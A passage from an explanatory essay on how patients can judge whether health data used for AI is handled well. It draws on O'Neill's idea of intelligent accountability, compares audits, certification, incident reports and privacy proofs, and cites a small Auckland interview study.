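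*Before and beyond trust* argues that enforceable rules should come before any appeal for trust. Voluntary codes of ethics reassure mainly people who already trust the company that wrote them. A penalty gives even a selfish company a reason to behave, so patients can rely on the company without believing in its goodwill. But this works only if the penalty is real, and the regulator that ruled against the Royal Free imposed no fine. Patients also have to trust the regulator to enforce the rules, and O'Neill doubts that the question of who guards the guardians has a complete answer.

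### What an outsider can check

Four kinds of evidence could help an outsider to judge how an operator handles data.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit | Safeguards worked in the cases and period that the auditor examined | Nobody copied the data before the audit, or will copy them afterwards |
| Certification | The organization met a published standard when the certifier checked | The standard covers the risk that worries the patient |
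| Published incidents | Certain failures happened, and how the operator responded | How many failures nobody found or reported |
| Technical proof | A method limits what its results can reveal | The operator uses the method correctly and on all the data |

Security certificates are easy to misread. ISO/IEC 27001, a widely used standard, mainly concerns whether an organization manages information security systematically. A certified hospital could still send patients' scans securely to a company without asking the patients, who might have refused.

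Incident reports can make a careful operator look worse than a careless one. Suppose staff at one hospital improperly open records ten times in a year and the hospital discovers nine cases. At another, staff do it 40 times and the hospital discovers four. If both publish what they find, the second will look more than twice as safe. Public lists also omit many incidents. The US health department publishes details of health care breaches that affect at least 500 people, so a case in which a clerk reads one neighbour's record won't appear there.

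Technical proof is the strongest of the four within its limits. Anyone with the right training can independently check the mathematical proof that a form of differential privacy keeps ε below 1. But the proof covers only the method. The company's software may contain a mistake, or the company may keep the original records in another database. Some computers can issue a signed statement identifying the program they are running, which an outsider can compare with published code. This helps outsiders check for software mistakes but can't reveal copies made before the data reached the computer.

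Simulated attacks, such as the random-label test for memorization, are a useful complement to a privacy proof. They give a lower bound on how much a model leaks, while a valid proof gives an upper bound on how much the method can leak.

O'Neill said in 2002, "Where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust." For data handling, this applies only to people who can check both the mathematics and the running system, and everyone else has to trust whoever did the checking.

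### Why patients depend on others to read the evidence

Publishing all this evidence wouldn't end that dependence, because few patients could interpret a security audit or a value of ε. O'Neill argues that some forms of accountability improve conduct without giving non-experts anything they can use. Evidence can be made easier to read by treating different things as equivalent, as school league tables do with top grades in different subjects. But anyone giving a health app a single privacy grade would have to decide how many months of storage are as bad as one extra recipient, and patients would disagree about that.

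O'Neill's alternative is "intelligent accountability". Independent examiners with enough time and experience assess an institution's work and report their judgment, and the public can question them and check specific claims. Patients then have to judge the examiners, which is easier than judging the software. They can ask who pays the examiners, whether they may publish criticism and whether they have ever given an institution a failing result.

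Patients can rely more on an auditor's approval if the auditor rejects most careless apps. Suppose 80 of 100 health apps are careful with data and 20 are careless. A lenient auditor approves 76 of the careful apps and 18 of the careless ones, so 81% of approved apps are careful, barely more than the 80% a patient could expect by choosing at random. A strict auditor approves the same 76 careful apps but only four careless ones, which raises the figure to 95%. Patients can't see these numbers, but they can notice if apps an auditor approved keep appearing in the news for leaking data.

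The New Zealand interviews suggest that some patients already think this way. Between October 2021 and February 2022, Dobson and colleagues spoke to 12 people who were using hospital services in Auckland. They discussed scenarios that included using past mammograms to develop AI, possibly with outside companies. Participants often didn't understand the technical details, but they were willing to support such uses if these helped other people and if the health service prevented harm. They were less comfortable when a company would profit. One called the use of data for AI "very much a matter that we would take on trust".

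The same participant attached conditions, asking for an independent audit as "a stamp of approval for people like me" and for "fierce watchdogs" from outside the health service's management. Other participants also wanted independent oversight. The study had only 12 participants, all referred by their clinicians, so it can't show how common such views are and may have missed people who distrust the service too much to take part. But the participant's position is reasonable, because someone who can't inspect an AI developer's servers can still find out whether a watchdog exists, who appoints it and what happened when it last raised an objection.
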